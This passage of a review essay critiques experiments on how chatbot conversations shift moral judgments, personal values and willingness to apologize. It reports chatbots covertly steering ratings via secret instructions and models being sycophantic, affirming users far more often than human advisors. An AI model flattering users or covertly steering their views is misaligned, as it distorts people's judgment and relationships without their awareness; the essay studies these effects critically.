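The average rating in the control rounds hardly moved, but this doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because the average combines low ratings that may rise with high ratings that may fall. For example, if a student rates two control cases 3 and 8, and regression brings them to 3.5 and 7.5, her average is 5.5 both times.

The "persuasion index", which Teng and colleagues use for their overall result, has a related flaw. For the discussed cases, it counts a move in the chatbot's direction as positive, so a low rating that rises and a high rating that falls both add to the score. For the control cases, it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so rises and falls partly cancel out. Regression to the mean alone would tend to give the discussed cases a higher score.

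Medical researchers deal with regression to the mean by giving the control group the same starting point. Cambridge Blog's *The mean side of the force* (2022) describes trials that admit only patients with high blood pressure, whose readings will fall somewhat even without treatment. Researchers assign these patients to treatment or control at random, so both groups regress equally, and any further fall in the treated group is an effect of the drug. The equivalent here is to compare discussed cases with control cases separately for those that started above 5 and those that started below 5.

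Teng and colleagues make this comparison in their supplement. Right after the conversation, ratings of the discussed cases had moved more than control ratings from the same side of the midpoint. If the chatbot had no effect, a difference this large would arise 0.8% of the time for strictness and 4.5% of the time for leniency. The control ratings had not detectably moved. So the immediate effect is probably real, but the evidence for leniency barely passes the usual 5% threshold, and the strictness comparison involves only about two dozen students.

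Their check on the follow-up is less convincing, because testing whether the persuasion lasted requires comparing the change from the first rating to the third in both sets of ratings, and they do not report that comparison. They compared the second ratings with the third instead. Control ratings above 5 had fallen over the two weeks, which they attribute to regression, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. They take this as evidence of lasting persuasion, but it means that the gap between the two sets shrank. Suppose both sets start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers one to 7.0 within five minutes, and it stays there. The other is still at 7.5 that day but drifts down to 7.0 over the next two weeks. The final ratings are then the same with or without the conversation, even though the first set shows a "lasting" drop.

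Splitting the control ratings also doesn't rule out the possibility that thinking about the case was enough to moderate the ratings. Students in the control rounds talked about pets, so they gave the case little further thought. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle, but five minutes of considering both sides may also lead people to more moderate ratings. A chatbot that discussed the same cases without pushing might therefore have had a similar effect.

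Choosing the direction at random for every case would deal with both problems. The chatbot would then push some low ratings further down, against regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues say they used random assignment, but the student's first rating determined the direction unless that rating was exactly 5.

### How long directed persuasion lasts

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomized which moral view a chatbot argued for. Their 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o and judged it again. One version argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming someone, and the other from the best overall consequences. Two weeks later, the participants judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers used the pattern of answers to calculate two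 scores, one for how strongly a person rejects harmful acts as such and one for how strongly they favour the best outcome.

The two groups started with similar scores. Right after the conversations, they differed by *d* = 0.90 on the score for rules and 0.98 on the score for outcomes, with each group leaning the way its chatbot had argued. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in the rules score had shrunk by about 40%, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. Regression to the mean cannot explain the remaining gaps, because it affects both groups alike. This experiment provides much better evidence than the Hong Kong one that directed moral persuasion can last two weeks, though its participants discussed 20 cases, compared with four in Hong Kong.

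Studies of other attitudes suggest that more of the effect would fade later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o about British politics remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation, but only 1.9 points remained 5 to 10 months later. Some effects seem to last better, at least at first. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no fading after 14 days in a controlled trial of 400 people, although it measured a general attitude to one's own opinions, not a moral judgment.

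Teng and colleagues suggest that AI may have a more lasting influence than people do, because earlier research found that conformity to other people wears off within about three days. That research, *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People*, showed participants only a peer group's ratings of how attractive faces were, which is very different from a five-minute discussion of right and wrong. A fair test would have people and chatbots argue for the same thing, as *AI out-persuades expert humans* did. In that study, the human persuaders' effect also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4.

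### Whether the students noticed

According to Teng and colleagues, the students were unaware that the chatbot was trying to influence them. The evidence is that, in ratings after each round, students found the persuasive chatbot and the one that chatted about pets similarly likable and convincing.

Neither question measures awareness, because people can like an advisor and find its arguments good while knowing which way it is arguing. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a conversation about cats and dogs. Finally, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove equality, because a comparison with 53 people would probably miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

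Other researchers have asked people more directly whether an AI influenced them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an AI whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The attitudes of those who used the AI moved toward that side. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most of them called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced them. Warning people beforehand did not reduce the shift. These results make the claim about the Hong Kong students more plausible, but people may overlook a suggestion that appears as they type more easily than a chatbot that questions them about their opinion for five minutes.

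The researchers could have asked the students after each round whether the chatbot was steering them toward stricter ratings, more lenient ones or neither. If the students couldn't tell, they would have answered "stricter" about as often when it was steering them toward leniency as when it was steering them toward strictness. The rounds about pets would have shown how often people suspect influence when there is none.

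### From four verdicts to values

Students who rate the manager's favouritism 7 instead of 8 have changed their verdict on the manager, but not necessarily how much weight they give to fairness. The description is one sentence long, so readers have to imagine the rest. A chatbot that asks what pressure the manager was under can lead them to assume there was some, which changes their beliefs about the facts and makes the promotion seem less bad by the standards they already had. The woman with the job offer knows her father, so a chatbot has fewer such gaps to fill in her case.

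Moral ratings of a single case also change without any persuasion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 49% of ratings changed within about a week, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. They argue that if people contradict themselves this easily, one judgment, or even a few, can't be strong evidence of a lasting trait. By the same reasoning, a new rating of the same case is weak evidence that the trait has changed.

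A value shift should also change ratings of cases that the chatbot never mentioned. Three of the eight cases were about favouritism: the manager, a judge who takes on a friend's criminal case, and a player who passes the ball only to his close friends. If discussing the manager made a student care less about fairness, she should also have become more lenient toward the judge and the player. Teng and colleagues do not report this comparison. The flat control average doesn't show whether values shifted, because the chatbot pushed ratings in both directions and the effects could cancel out. The rounds also came in random order, so students gave some of their first control ratings after the chatbot had already tried to sway them.

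In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues looked beyond the cases under discussion. They had 274 Americans judge the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or alone, then say whether they would vote for 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation. The chatbot that argued from rules raised people's scores for rejecting harmful acts, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for the policies. The researchers conclude that the chatbot changed policy views by changing moral inclinations. But they assigned only the chatbots at random, not the scores, so something else could explain the link between scores and policy views. Religious belief, for example, could make people both stricter about moral rules and more opposed to euthanasia. The chatbot that argued from consequences also raised the score it targeted, but had no detectable effect on policy views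 through that score.

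## A neutral AI conversation measured with a values questionnaire

The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had secret instructions to push students' ratings in a particular direction. Even a chatbot that sets out both sides and leaves the decision to the user has to choose which considerations to mention and how much to say about each. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking to such a chatbot changes people's values. They had participants fill in a questionnaire about what matters to them in life rather than give verdicts on a case.

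The 200 participants, all US adults, gave advice on three dilemmas from real Reddit posts. In one, the writer could take a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner likes their current city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old pays half of his household's rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability, but he has just signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away. The researchers picked dilemmas in which someone's own plans conflict with what other people need or expect, and advice either way would be defensible.

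After reading each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and then filled in the questionnaire. No one used AI for the first dilemma. Before writing their advice on the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each), and the other 50 read a fixed text. The order of the dilemmas varied, so each came second for some participants.

All three models had the same instructions, which were to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending an action, arguing for any value or settling the dilemma. Every conversation opened with a scripted message asking what was worth considering, so the model couldn't start by agreeing with the participant's opinion. After that, participants wrote whatever they liked, and could move on once they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

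The 50 people who read the fixed text were the static-text control group. The text was about 350 words and combined answers from the same three models. It appeared on the same screen under the same "thinking partner" label, but participants couldn't reply. If people who had a conversation changed more than these readers did, reading AI-written text couldn't by itself explain the difference.

### Schwartz's circle of values

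The questionnaire comes from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) summarizes. Schwartz identified ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, and later divided them into 19. He arranged them in a circle with four broad groups. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, so people who care about one tend to care about the other, while values on opposite sides conflict.

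| Group | What it covers | Focus | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty | Personal | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Success, status, power | Personal | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Tradition, security, conformity | Social | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Helping others, equality, tolerance | Social | Self-enhancement |

The ambition of the woman with the job offer falls under self-enhancement, and her wish to help her father falls under self-transcendence. If she also thinks children should honour their parents, that belief falls under conservation.

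The full questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, has 57 short portraits of people. Participants rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *Turkish teachers’ values with rational and non-rational truth and teacher emotions* gives two portraits from an older version, which begin "He thinks it is important to be ambitious" and "It's very important to her to help the people around her." The portraits don't mention the dilemma, so a change in these ratings is better evidence of a value shift than a new verdict on the case people have just discussed.

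### Three forms and one score

Rahman and colleagues split the questionnaire into three forms, each with 19 portraits, one for each value. Participants filled in a different form after each dilemma, because many would have remembered and repeated their earlier answers if they had rated the same portraits three times.

The researchers first tried the forms on another 100 people. Scores on different forms had an average correlation of 0.79, which is good for such short forms. But average scores for openness and self-enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points between forms, about as large as the effect the experiment went on to find. If everyone had received the same form after the second dilemma, a difference between forms could have looked like a change in values. The researchers avoided this by rotating the forms in the same way in every group and adjusting for the remaining differences.

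The main outcome is a person's average rating of the personal portraits minus her average rating of the social ones. Each form has four portraits for openness (O), three for self-enhancement (E), five for conservation (C) and five for self-transcendence (T), so the score is:

personal focus = (4O + 3E) ÷ 7 − (5C + 5T) ÷ 10

Suppose a participant's averages are 4.0 for openness, 3.0 for self-enhancement, 3.6 for conservation and 5.0 for self-transcendence. Her personal average is 25 ÷ 7, or 3.57, and her social average is 43 ÷ 10, or 4.30. Her score is −0.73, so she puts more weight on social values. If she rates the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher on the next form, her personal average rises to 4.00 and her score to −0.30, a change of 0.43.

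This rise is not yet an estimate of what the conversation did, because she might also have changed without it. Writing advice on two family conflicts, or just filling in the questionnaire again, could change anyone's answers. The researchers therefore subtracted the change in the control group:

effect = (conversation group after − before) − (control group after − before)

If the conversation group's average rises from −0.73 to −0.30 and the control group's rises from −0.73 to −0.63, the effect is 0.43 − 0.10 = 0.33. Subtracting the control group's change removes whatever affects both groups equally, including regression to the mean, and any gap between the groups at the start. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conversation, which is a reasonable assumption when researchers assign people at random.

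### The shift and its disappearance

At the start, all four groups put slightly more weight on social values than personal ones, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second dilemma, the three conversation groups had moved to the personal side. The table shows the difference in changes for each model.

| | After the conversation | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | +0.38 | 0.46 |
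| Gemini | +0.31 | 0.37 |

Each estimate in points has a margin of error of about 0.26, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger, and the differences between the models could easily be due to chance. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points more than in the control group.

Rahman and colleagues write that the pattern appeared independently with each model. The three conversation groups were separate, but the researchers compared all of them with the same 50 readers. If those readers happened to change unusually little after the second dilemma, all three estimates would be too high. The agreement between the models is therefore weaker evidence for the pattern than agreement between three separate experiments would be.

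After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the conversation groups' scores differed from the control group's by −0.06 to +0.08. The conversation groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group's had risen by 0.11, so the control group's rise closed roughly a third of the gap. The published changes imply that the conversation groups kept about half of their initial rise, and that the control group ended up about as far above its own starting point. Without a control group, researchers would have concluded that half of the effect lasted.

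The margin of error is just as wide here, so any one model could still have a remaining effect of a quarter of a point. Why the shift faded is also unclear. In the third part of the session, participants spent about six minutes reading a new dilemma and writing about it. The effect may have worn off with time, or the new subject may have displaced it.

Either way, this looks more like an effect of presentation than a lasting change in weights. The conversation seems to have brought personal goals to mind for a few minutes. Rahman and colleagues interpret it similarly, distinguishing a person's stable ranking of values from the priorities that are active during a particular decision. They argue that a short shift still matters because people often consult a chatbot while making a decision. If the woman accepts the job at the end of her conversation, her choice still affects her father even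 if her priorities return to normal that evening.

### How concern for others can seem to fall

Two people who rank the values in the same order may still use the rating scale differently, with one giving nearly every portrait a 5 and the other a 3. Schwartz therefore recommends centring, or subtracting a person's average rating across all the portraits from each of her scores. A centred score shows how much a value matters to her compared with her other values.

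Centring can also be misleading. Suppose the participant in the example rated the 19 portraits 4.0 on average. If she then rates the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher, her total rises from 76 to 79 and her average to 4.16.

| | Raw before | Raw after | Centred before | Centred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Self-transcendence | 5.0 | 5.0 | +1.00 | +0.84 |

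She cares about other people exactly as much as before, but her centred score for self-transcendence has dropped by 0.16. Similarly, the centred score for self-transcendence fell in the experiment's conversation groups, while the raw score fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points and the average rating of all the portraits rose by 0.07 to 0.26. Rahman and colleagues point out that participants did not report a comparable loss of concern for others.

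Their main result does not depend on centring, because centring subtracts the same number from the personal and social averages and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Centring causes a problem only when someone reads a single group's centred score as an absolute level. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

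Participants mostly gave more weight to ambition and success, without giving much less to other people. The paper's title compares people's values to a compass needle briefly deflected by a magnet, but a needle can't swing toward one pole without swinging away from the other. Both patterns count as a value shift if values are relative weights. Still, "the chatbot made people more ambitious" would be a fairer summary than "the chatbot made people care less about others".

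### Opinions of the AI

Participants rated the AI on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. They liked all three models, with average ratings above the midpoint on every measure. Their ratings did not predict who shifted. Together, the seven measures explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could easily happen by chance with 150 people. The static text also got good ratings, only slightly below the live models'.

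A company therefore could not detect this kind of influence by asking users what they think of its chatbot. But if people who like an AI are slightly easier to sway, this experiment would probably not have shown it. Each person's shift is the difference between their scores on two short forms, and much of that difference is measurement error unrelated to their opinion of the AI.

### Traces of the conversation in the advice

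Rahman and colleagues also checked whether participants' advice echoed their conversations. Counting the words that the advice shares with the chatbot's messages can't show this on its own, even if common words such as "the" are ignored, because any two texts about a sports scholarship will share words like "scholarship" and "law", even if neither writer has seen the other's text.

To allow for this, the researchers made the same count with messages from another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Suppose someone's advice contains 40 different content words, of which 16 occur in her own chatbot's messages and 14 in the messages another participant received. The extra two words, or 5% of the 40, are the overlap specific to her conversation. The actual figure averaged between 5% and 7% for the three models. Measuring similarity in meaning gave the same pattern.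 The longest run of shared content words averaged about one and a half, so participants were not copying whole phrases.

The researchers take this as evidence that people reused their chatbot's language. But chatbots also pick up their users' words, so the influence could run the other way. If a participant writes that the 23-year-old is "burned out", the model will probably repeat the phrase, and she may use it again in her advice, as she would have without the model. Her advice would then resemble her own conversation more than anyone else's. Counting only the words that the chatbot used first would measure its influence better.

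The overlap did not explain who shifted toward personal values. Advice from people who had used the same model also did not become detectably more alike. The dilemma largely determined what people wrote about, and whether they had talked to a chatbot or read the fixed text made almost no difference.

### What else differed between the groups

The conversation groups spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second dilemma and the control group about 9, a typical difference of 3.7 minutes. The conversation groups also had to write messages, so they probably thought harder about the problem. Thinking longer about a conflict may increase sympathy for the person who wants to leave home or take the job. People who received longer replies did not shift more, but that is weak evidence about the effect of their own thinking. Asking a control group to write notes for the same length of time would help to separate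 the effect of the conversation from the effect of longer thought.

The groups also differed in what they read. The fixed text only restated facts and considerations already in the dilemma, while a live model could raise new ones, for instance that someone who gives up a career may come to resent their family. Some of the effect may therefore come from new content, which a static text could also have supplied. The paper reports the length and similarity of the models' replies, but not how often the models favoured one side despite their instructions.

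No group worked entirely without AI, so if the fixed text changed people's values, the experiment would measure only the conversation's additional effect. The control group's scores rose slightly, but it is unclear whether the text, the dilemmas or the repeated questionnaire caused this. The experiment also cannot show whether talking to a friend would have had the same effect as talking to the AI.

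It is even less clear whether the shift affected anyone's advice, because the researchers did not score which side participants recommended. They could have compared how many people in each group told the 23-year-old to move out. If more had done so after a conversation, that would at least have shown that advice shifted along with values. The trolley studies have the opposite gap, since they recorded verdicts but not values.

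The dilemmas also belonged to strangers, so participants had nothing to lose. Rahman and colleagues note that advising someone else makes people think more about ideals than about practical concerns. People facing their own decision might hold firmer views, or they might talk longer and reveal more, giving a chatbot more information to use.

### Why toward personal values

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects the models' own values. Earlier studies found that commercial models tend to express the outlook of Western, educated and wealthy populations, who put more weight on independence and achievement. But when Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach gave popular models the same questionnaire (*Do LLMs Have Values?*, 2025), the models generally emphasized concern for others. If people simply absorbed those values, they should have shifted in the opposite direction. However, a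 model's questionnaire answers may not match what it emphasizes in a conversation, so this result doesn't rule out Rahman and colleagues' explanation.

A simpler explanation is the choice of dilemmas. In all three, the person asking for advice could pursue their own plans, but doing so would make things somewhat harder for people close to them. A thoughtful discussion of a young man who already pays half the rent may well make self-sacrifice look less attractive. The same models might have shifted participants toward social values if the dilemmas had been about people who neglect their families for work, but the study can't test this because its three dilemmas have the same structure.

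### Earlier attempts to change people's values

Psychologists have long tried to change people's values on purpose. Russo and colleagues found 25 such experiments, most of them with students and most aimed at making people care more about others. The effects were generally small to medium, though experiments that didn't change values may not have been published. Rahman and colleagues found a shift of similar size, even though their chatbots had no instructions to change anyone's values.

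In one of these experiments, reported in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues had 175 students rank 16 values. Most of them then saw a made-up ranking, attributed to their fellow students, that put one of Schwartz's four groups of values at the top, and wrote an explanation of why students might hold those values. Finally, they ranked 16 different values. When the false ranking favoured self-transcendence, the new self-transcendence values rose by an average of 2.3 places and self-enhancement values fell by 2.6, while the other two groups hardly moved.

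Rankings have the same built-in trade-off as centred scores, because one value can rise only if another falls. The arithmetic would have allowed the loss to be spread over all three remaining groups, but almost all of it fell on the opposite one, as the circle predicts. Participants in the chatbot experiment gave ratings, so they could raise self-enhancement without lowering anything else, and that is roughly what they did.

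Russo and colleagues describe a closer comparison, an experiment by Shengquan Ye and Ting Kin Ng in which students in China looked at ten pictures related to either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures raised the importance students gave to personal values (*d* = 0.40), and the Chinese ones raised the importance they gave to social values (*d* = 0.43). The experiment had no control group, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those for the chatbots. Still, if ten pictures can move people about as far on the same scale, the shift after a ten-minute conversation is less surprising and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was persuaded.

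There is little other evidence that neutral chatbots have such effects. Rahman and colleagues cite *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) as an example of a neutral chatbot changing preferences. In that study, 336 Americans rated how much the government should spend on defence before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral. After the neutral conversations, support for spending fell by an average of 0.25 points on an eight-point scale. The change was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation.

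The effects of deliberate attempts to change values can last much longer than the chatbots' effect. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) gave students 30 minutes of exercises designed to make them value helping others more, and the increase was still present four weeks later. According to Russo and colleagues, the exercises included recalling a time when they had helped someone and writing an essay to persuade others that helping is important. Unlike the chatbot users, who considered both sides of someone else's problem, the students came up with their own arguments for one value.

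Few of the 25 experiments included a later follow-up, so we don't know how often such changes last. Russo and colleagues think a lasting change is more likely when its trigger is gradual and repeated. Participants in the chatbot experiment had only one conversation, but people who regularly take their problems to a chatbot may have one every few days. If each conversation briefly brings the same values to mind, the effects could add up, or people could get used to them. Testing this would require following regular users for months.

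## AI advice on people's own conflicts and decisions

Rahman and colleagues had people discuss strangers' problems with a chatbot. People who consult a chatbot privately usually ask about their own problems, and the chatbot gets only their side. This makes sycophancy, an advisor's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or has done, a particular worry. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such affirmation affects people who have fallen out with someone. Two used imagined conflicts, and the third used a real conflict from each participant's life.

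### Imagined conflicts and real ones

The researchers took the imagined conflicts from four posts on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had defended them. In one post, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants imagined that they had written the post, then read one AI reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were in the wrong.

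They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right their behaviour had been, from 1 to 7. The measure of willingness to repair is the average of their ratings of three statements: that they should apologize, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves so it wouldn't happen again.

In the live experiment, participants recalled a real conflict similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. They discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o for eight rounds and then gave the same ratings. The table shows how ratings in the sycophantic groups differed from those in the non-sycophantic groups, in points and as a percentage of the non-sycophantic average.

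| | Imagined, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined, named source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The percentages depend on the answers being numbered 1 to 7. If the same seven answers were numbered 0 to 6, the 28% would become about 35% and the 10% about 13%, so standardized effects are safer to compare. Judging by the published confidence intervals, willingness to repair fell by about *d* = 0.9 in the first imagined experiment and 0.26 in the live one.

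A warm, chatty tone made no detectable difference to either rating. Whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply didn't matter either, although they trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it. Krügel and colleagues had similarly found in their trolley experiments that the named source mattered little.

Several things could explain why the effect was smaller for real conflicts. People remember their own quarrels and probably formed an opinion about them long before the chat, whereas someone who reads a paragraph about a Christmas announcement knows nothing else about it, so the reply's verdict may determine their opinion. Participants with imagined conflicts had also just written a message explaining why they were in the right or in the wrong, and may have wanted their ratings to agree with it.

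### Two advisors on opposite sides

Both advisors in the live chat took a side, including the "non-sycophantic" one. According to the instructions in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, one model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 10% is therefore the gap between people whose advisor defended them and people whose advisor politely condemned them, and either the affirmation or the criticism could have produced all of it.

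Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A group that rated its conflicts without any chat would have avoided this problem. The researchers also checked how GPT-4o and GPT-5, without special instructions, would have replied at each point in the same conversations. Both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the sycophantic model's than to the critical model's. The sycophantic group therefore resembles ordinary use more closely, and the result could equally be described as a critical chatbot making people more willing to apologize than an ordinary one does.

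Comparing sycophantic advice with no advice could give a different result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, such as investing or sharing money, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot and others did not. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Even a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic did not detectably push them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. This may not carry over to a quarrel, where the chatbot knows only what the user has told it, but it means nobody can assume that an agreeable chatbot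 leaves people less willing to make up than no chatbot would.

It is also unclear which advisor was right about the real conflicts, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately looked for situations where reasonable arguments could support either party. Some participants who talked to the critical model may have come to feel they owed an apology when they didn't owe one. The live experiment is good evidence that the advisors shifted people's choices, but it can't show that the sycophantic group's judgments were distorted rather than the critical group's.

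The lack of a neutral group also affects the findings on trust. In the live chat, people rated the sycophantic model 8% to 9% higher on trust than a model that told them they had behaved unacceptably, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one, they found the flattering one less useful and less enjoyable. People may want some validation, but not as much as possible.

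A rating after one conversation is not enough to support the word "dependence" in the title of Cheng's paper. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a longer study. By the end, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. When they could choose, most preferred the sycophantic AI to more balanced versions because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought the advice was better.

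### Leaving out the other person

Why would affirmation make people less willing to repair a relationship? Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophantic replies keep people's attention on themselves. In the live chats, the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, and fewer than 10% of its replies brought up how that person might see things. The critical model did so much more often. (GPT-4o did the counting, and two people checked a sample of 100 replies for each measure.)

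This analysis was exploratory, and the difference might be a by-product of the verdict. An explanation of why someone behaved badly almost has to mention the person they hurt. If so, people might become more willing to apologize because the advice convinced them they were at fault, whether or not it made them think about the other person's feelings.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the verdict and the other person's perspective independently. Some people would read that the Christmas announcement was perfectly reasonable, along with a description of how painful it must have been for the sister-in-law. Others would read that it was wrong because the couple had agreed to keep the news secret, with nothing about her feelings. The affirming reply should leave people more willing to make amends than the critical one if attention to the other person matters, and less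 willing if the verdict does. Comparing conversations within one group would be less convincing, because users who are already worried about the other person will mention that person more, and the chatbot will then do the same.

The answer also affects what kind of change this is. If the reply only kept the user from thinking about the other person, a phone call from that person could undo the effect. If it persuaded the user that she had done nothing wrong, her judgment of the conflict has changed, but her values may not have. Cheng's participants rated only one conflict each, so the experiments can't show that anyone's values changed.

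### The human baseline from Reddit

Before these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with people and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The preprint's figures for general advice questions suggest that this is a difference in percentage points. Among replies that took an explicit side, 39% of the human ones affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, compared with an average of about 87% for the models. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, and it means the models affirmed users more than twice as often. The researchers left out replies that took no explicit side, which were the majority.

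Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the preprint's human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect to argue. They are right about the source. Of the 3,027 questions, 39 had answers from professional advice columnists, and the other 2,988 had answers from Reddit forums, mostly the comment with the most votes. Strangers may vote for a blunt put-down that the person who asked would never vote for. A second comparison used 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The human consensus did so in 0%, because the researchers had selected only posts where it went against the poster.

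Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a related criticism in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng argues that highly rated comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, and that people are often sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use AI in several roles. They defend using strangers with no stake in the conflict as the baseline, since many users treat a chatbot as a neutral outsider. They leave open how friends or relatives would compare, but report that the findings held with judgments from paid online workers. This check answers the narrow objection about Reddit's culture fairly well, though strangers who are paid to judge a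 post still don't have to face its author. Maier and colleagues also found the AI more sycophantic than matched human advisors in live chats.

The criticism mainly concerns how much more sycophantic AI is than people. It doesn't affect the differences in the table above, because those experiments randomly assigned people to different AI replies and never used human advice as the comparison. It does have some bearing on how to interpret the experiments with imagined conflicts. Cheng and colleagues say that sycophancy distorted people's judgment, but for these conflicts the forum's verdict is the only evidence of what undistorted judgment looks like. In one of the four, a woman defends her 16-year-old daughter, who refused to cook dinner for an aunt, and tells the aunt she is "delusional" to treat the girl as a personal chef. A reader could side with the mother without being influenced by a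 chatbot.

### Following advice two or three weeks later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, followed up with participants to ask what they had done, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked people what they should do. In July 2025, 2,302 adults in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships. These eight groups covered every combination of three chatbot features: whether it had extra safety instructions, whether its advice was specific or general, and whether it knew the person's details and questionnaire answers. The control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

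Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Giving the chatbot the person's details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two features made no detectable difference. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The 75.6% who followed the chatbot's advice may include people who would have done the same thing without it, such as someone who already planned to see a doctor when the chatbot suggested it. The hobby group can't show how common this was, because its members reported on advice about hobbies. Measuring it would require a group of people who had similar problems but received no advice, and asking both groups which actions they took from the same list.

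People also had many chances to follow advice, since a chatbot can make ten suggestions in 20 minutes. Someone who acted on just one could truthfully say they had followed its advice. If people had a 13% chance of doing each of ten suggested things anyway, independently of the others, 75% would do at least one (1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 0.75). The personal-advice chatbots made more suggestions than the hobby chatbot, which could explain part of the 16-point gap. Conversations with a higher density of advice did have higher rates of following it.

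People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that they had rated as surprising. This suggests that they weren't only doing what they had already planned, since people are unlikely to be surprised by a suggestion they were about to carry out anyway. But it is only a correlation, because Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how surprising the advice was. People also don't seem to follow all the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalized AI, cites Landes, Francis and Everett's finding that people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

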